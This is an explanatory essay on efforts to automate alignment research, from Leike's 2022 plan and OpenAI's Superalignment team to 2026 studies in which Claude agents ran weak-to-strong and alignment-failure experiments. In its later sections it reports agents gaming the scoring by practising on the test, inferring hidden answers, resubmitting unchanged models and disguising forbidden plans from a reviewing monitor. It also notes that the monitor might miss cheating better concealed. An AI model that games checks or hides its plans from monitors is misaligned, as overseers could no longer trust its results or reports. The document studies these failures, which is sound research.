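Paul Christiano gave a stronger defence of AI help in a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He called weak AI systems that improve alignment "extremely important" and a significant part of his optimism. He thought getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. But he saw many ways handing over the work could fail, so he wanted people to keep doing alignment research in the meantime.

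Since then, AI has become much better at carrying out research, which makes the work left to people more important. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is now turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. AI can suggest formal versions of a concern, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge whether they capture it. In March 2026, Africa thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months and wanted the field to stop paying for extra capacity to implement ideas. Cheaper experiments would make researchers with good judgement more valuable, because they could test more of their ideas.

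## From assistants to automated researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic

People still did most of the thinking when they used the tools that Kirchner's team built in 2022. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wanted AI to take over much of that too. He set out the idea in *Alignment MVP*, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* dates to March 2022, the same month as the team's survey. An MVP, or minimal viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's was an AI system just aligned enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

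### OpenAI's plan

Leike thought people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves. The system he proposed would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would not need the open internet, and it would not have to share everything it knew, as long as it sometimes produced something helpful. An organisation with too few researchers could then buy computing power and use it to make progress on alignment.

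The plan depends on good alignment research being easier to recognise than to produce. Leike asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of 1,000,000. Readers attacked this point in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the Alignment Forum's link to his post. One critic argued that a search for proposals that impress a reviewer will also find proposals that fool the reviewer. Another commenter illustrated the problem with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, the chance that a randomly chosen promising one is correct is

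2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Choosing the most impressive proposals doesn't improve these odds, so the missing information has to come from elsewhere. But nobody trying to write a good proposal picks at random from all the persuasive ones, and a defender of the plan replied that the same count would make human research look hopeless too.

Leike doubted that unaided people could reject every bad proposal. Rejecting some good ones would matter less, since the system could generate more. He was more optimistic about people working with AI assistants that look for flaws.

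By August 2022 this was OpenAI's strategy. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, lists three kinds of work: training AI with human feedback, training AI to help people evaluate AI, and training AI to do alignment research. There was some evidence that AI could help with evaluation, since people found on average 50 per cent more flaws in a model's summaries when the model criticised them. Leike, Schulman and Wu also acknowledged that the plan could fail because the least capable model that can help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use without proper alignment.

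In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI added a four-year deadline and committed 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far. A new team led by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align AI much smarter than people. To test its methods, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the tests caught them.

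The team lasted less than a year. According to the Longterm Wiki, Leike resigned in May 2024, said that OpenAI had not given his team the computing power it needed, and joined Anthropic. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

### Did Kirchner get there first?

Kirchner's work came before Leike's post, since #IAN dates from 2021 and already had alignment research as a half-joking goal. But Christiano and Ought had worked on related ideas before #IAN, and the team never claimed to be first. *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* called the team's project "similar in motivation" to Ought's Elicit. That December, Thibodeau wrote that using AI to improve alignment was not a new idea, and credited Christiano and Leike.

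The only overlap in content is that Kirchner's team was collecting alignment texts from the web when Leike suggested that a language model trained on such texts could discuss alignment and generate ideas. In its announcement, the team stressed keeping a human in the loop, whereas OpenAI wanted to hand over nearly all the intellectual work to AI. The announcement also lacks the central step of OpenAI's plan, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next.

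There is little evidence that the team influenced the plan. In a footnote to the suggestion about alignment texts, Leike wrote that other researchers had started on this approach but didn't name them. If he meant Kirchner's team, he knew of its work, but he could still have reached the idea independently. Kirchner's later contribution is much clearer, because he joined OpenAI and worked on one of the plan's main technical problems.

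### Weak-to-strong generalization

That problem is how people can train AI systems that are smarter than they are. In 2023 Kirchner, Collin Burns, Leike and others at OpenAI studied it with a small model in the place of the human and a larger one in the place of the smarter AI. The small model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the large model trains on those labels. If the large model ends up better than its supervisor, the researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It can happen because the labels bring out abilities that the large model already has. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

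PGR = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the strong model gets 75 per cent after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 80 per cent. Then the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75.

### Nine agents on one problem

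A program can calculate PGR without human judgement, which makes the problem convenient for AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Kirchner and Leike, described giving the problem to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, wrote the code, trained the models and shared their findings on a forum. A server gave them a PGR score for each attempt. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

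Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. One of their simple methods trained the strong model on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them in smaller steps. It scored 0.68, almost three times the human result.

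According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people still shaped the search by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still nearly three times as well as the human baseline. Stricter guidance also hurt performance, because a fixed sequence of steps kept the agents from trying a small experiment before they committed to full training.

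The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents discovered. They could submit as many attempts as they liked, which let them practise on the test. Some trained many versions of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Agents also used the scores to work out some of the hidden answers. On maths problems, one ignored the weak supervisor and chose whichever answer was most common, and on coding tasks agents ran the code to see if it worked. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified the entries that gamed the maths and coding tasks.

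Results on new tasks are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and even the coding score was double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on coding.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method described in the technical report had scored only 0.78, so the trial doesn't show whether the best method would have worked. The team suspects it did a poor job of drawing out what the larger model already knew, since it tried only one simple way of asking the model to choose between two answers.

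### Ten alignment failures

In Kirchner's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents worked on ten known faults of language models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each agent repeated the same steps:

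1. It read the survey and the results so far, then chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper, which it could not change after seeing the result.
3. Another model checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules. For example, agents could not train on test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
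5. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the result with the other agents.

Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, counted towards the score for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then combined the shares using the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n numbers, so an agent could not do well by fixing two problems and ignoring the third. For example, shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give ∛(0.5 × 0.5 × 0) = 0, while their ordinary average is 0.33.

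According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the improvement also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and it appeared on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, the trained models also did better in audits with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to invent situations that might provoke bad behaviour in another. The improvement did not generalize when agents worked with only one benchmark.

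Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced its general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. This check was lenient. In an appendix to the first version, they reported that instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the check could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in 1,000. Some runs shared a starting model, so they were not fully independent, but the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions.

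### Agents against researchers

The paper also compares the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents found a method better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of them, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

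The comparison is biased towards the agents. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic compares the 85 per cent of the gap that the agents closed with the researchers' 20 per cent, which is an average over six people. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

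Human ideas did not help the agents in the August study either. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. One likely reason is that many of the August failures already had published remedies, which the agents could find without a researcher's suggestion. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier work. Without the literature survey, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the sycophancy gap, down from 29.4 per cent, though this was tested only once. Because the agents were general-purpose models that looked up what they needed, they also largely avoided the shortage of alignment texts that had worried a commenter on *Beliefs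 and disagreements about automating alignment*.

A monitor that read the agents' work afterwards flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent) as cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In others, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor read the agents' reasoning, which usually revealed their intentions, so it might miss cheating by a model that concealed them better.

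In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8. This experiment comes closest to OpenAI's idea of using one AI system to align its successor. But the 65 per cent comes from a Petri audit whose results Sonnet 5 was working to improve, so it is weaker evidence than the results on hidden benchmarks in the main study.

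The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "Reliably" from the title and adds "Well-characterized". It also describes the human ideas as "one-shot" and adds "largely" to the claim that the methods preserved general abilities. The main results stayed the same, and the new wording fits them better.

### When people cannot check the work

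Much of alignment research has no score for agents to improve. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that this makes automation dangerous even if the agents are not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of their own). They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. Training an agent to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks also rewards mistakes the reviewers miss.

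Deciding whether a new AI system is safe involves several such tasks. Researchers cannot give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm, so they have to test something safer, such as its honesty in a simulated conversation, and judge from the result how it would behave in the real world. They also have to combine the results of many tests. If two tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous system and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1 per cent. If both tests have the same flaw, the chance is still 10 per cent. Agents built on the same model are likely to share flaws, so a hundred studies by them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

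Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than human researchers' mistakes, partly because they are unfamiliar. For instance, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an error in alignment research might come to light only after a company has released a dangerous system.

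Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that their own problems are comparatively safe to automate, because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix works. This is a good way to tell whether a method improved a particular score, provided that the agents can't tamper with the scoring. It doesn't establish that the benchmarks measure what matters, which is the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Some of the benchmarks also use an AI model as the judge, as do the Petri audits. Chen and colleagues called the deciding benchmark "objective" in the first version but later removed the word.

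They also accept that the results may not extend to open-ended research. New or rare failures may have no benchmark. Others may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each attempt at a fix would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment research could then fall behind work on making AI more capable, where results are easier to measure.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes the broader objection that companies relying on AI to align its successors are admitting they cannot solve the problem themselves, and are betting on a technique that nobody has used before. The 2026 studies are early trials of that technique, but on much easier problems than aligning a superintelligence.

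Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision will eventually help with the harder tasks. If agents find a training method that works across many subjects, researchers could use it to train AI to evaluate work that people cannot judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues also consider this kind of generalization a leading option, but point out that nobody can directly check whether it has worked on a task people cannot evaluate. In the April study, one method improved results in maths but worsened them in coding, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers.
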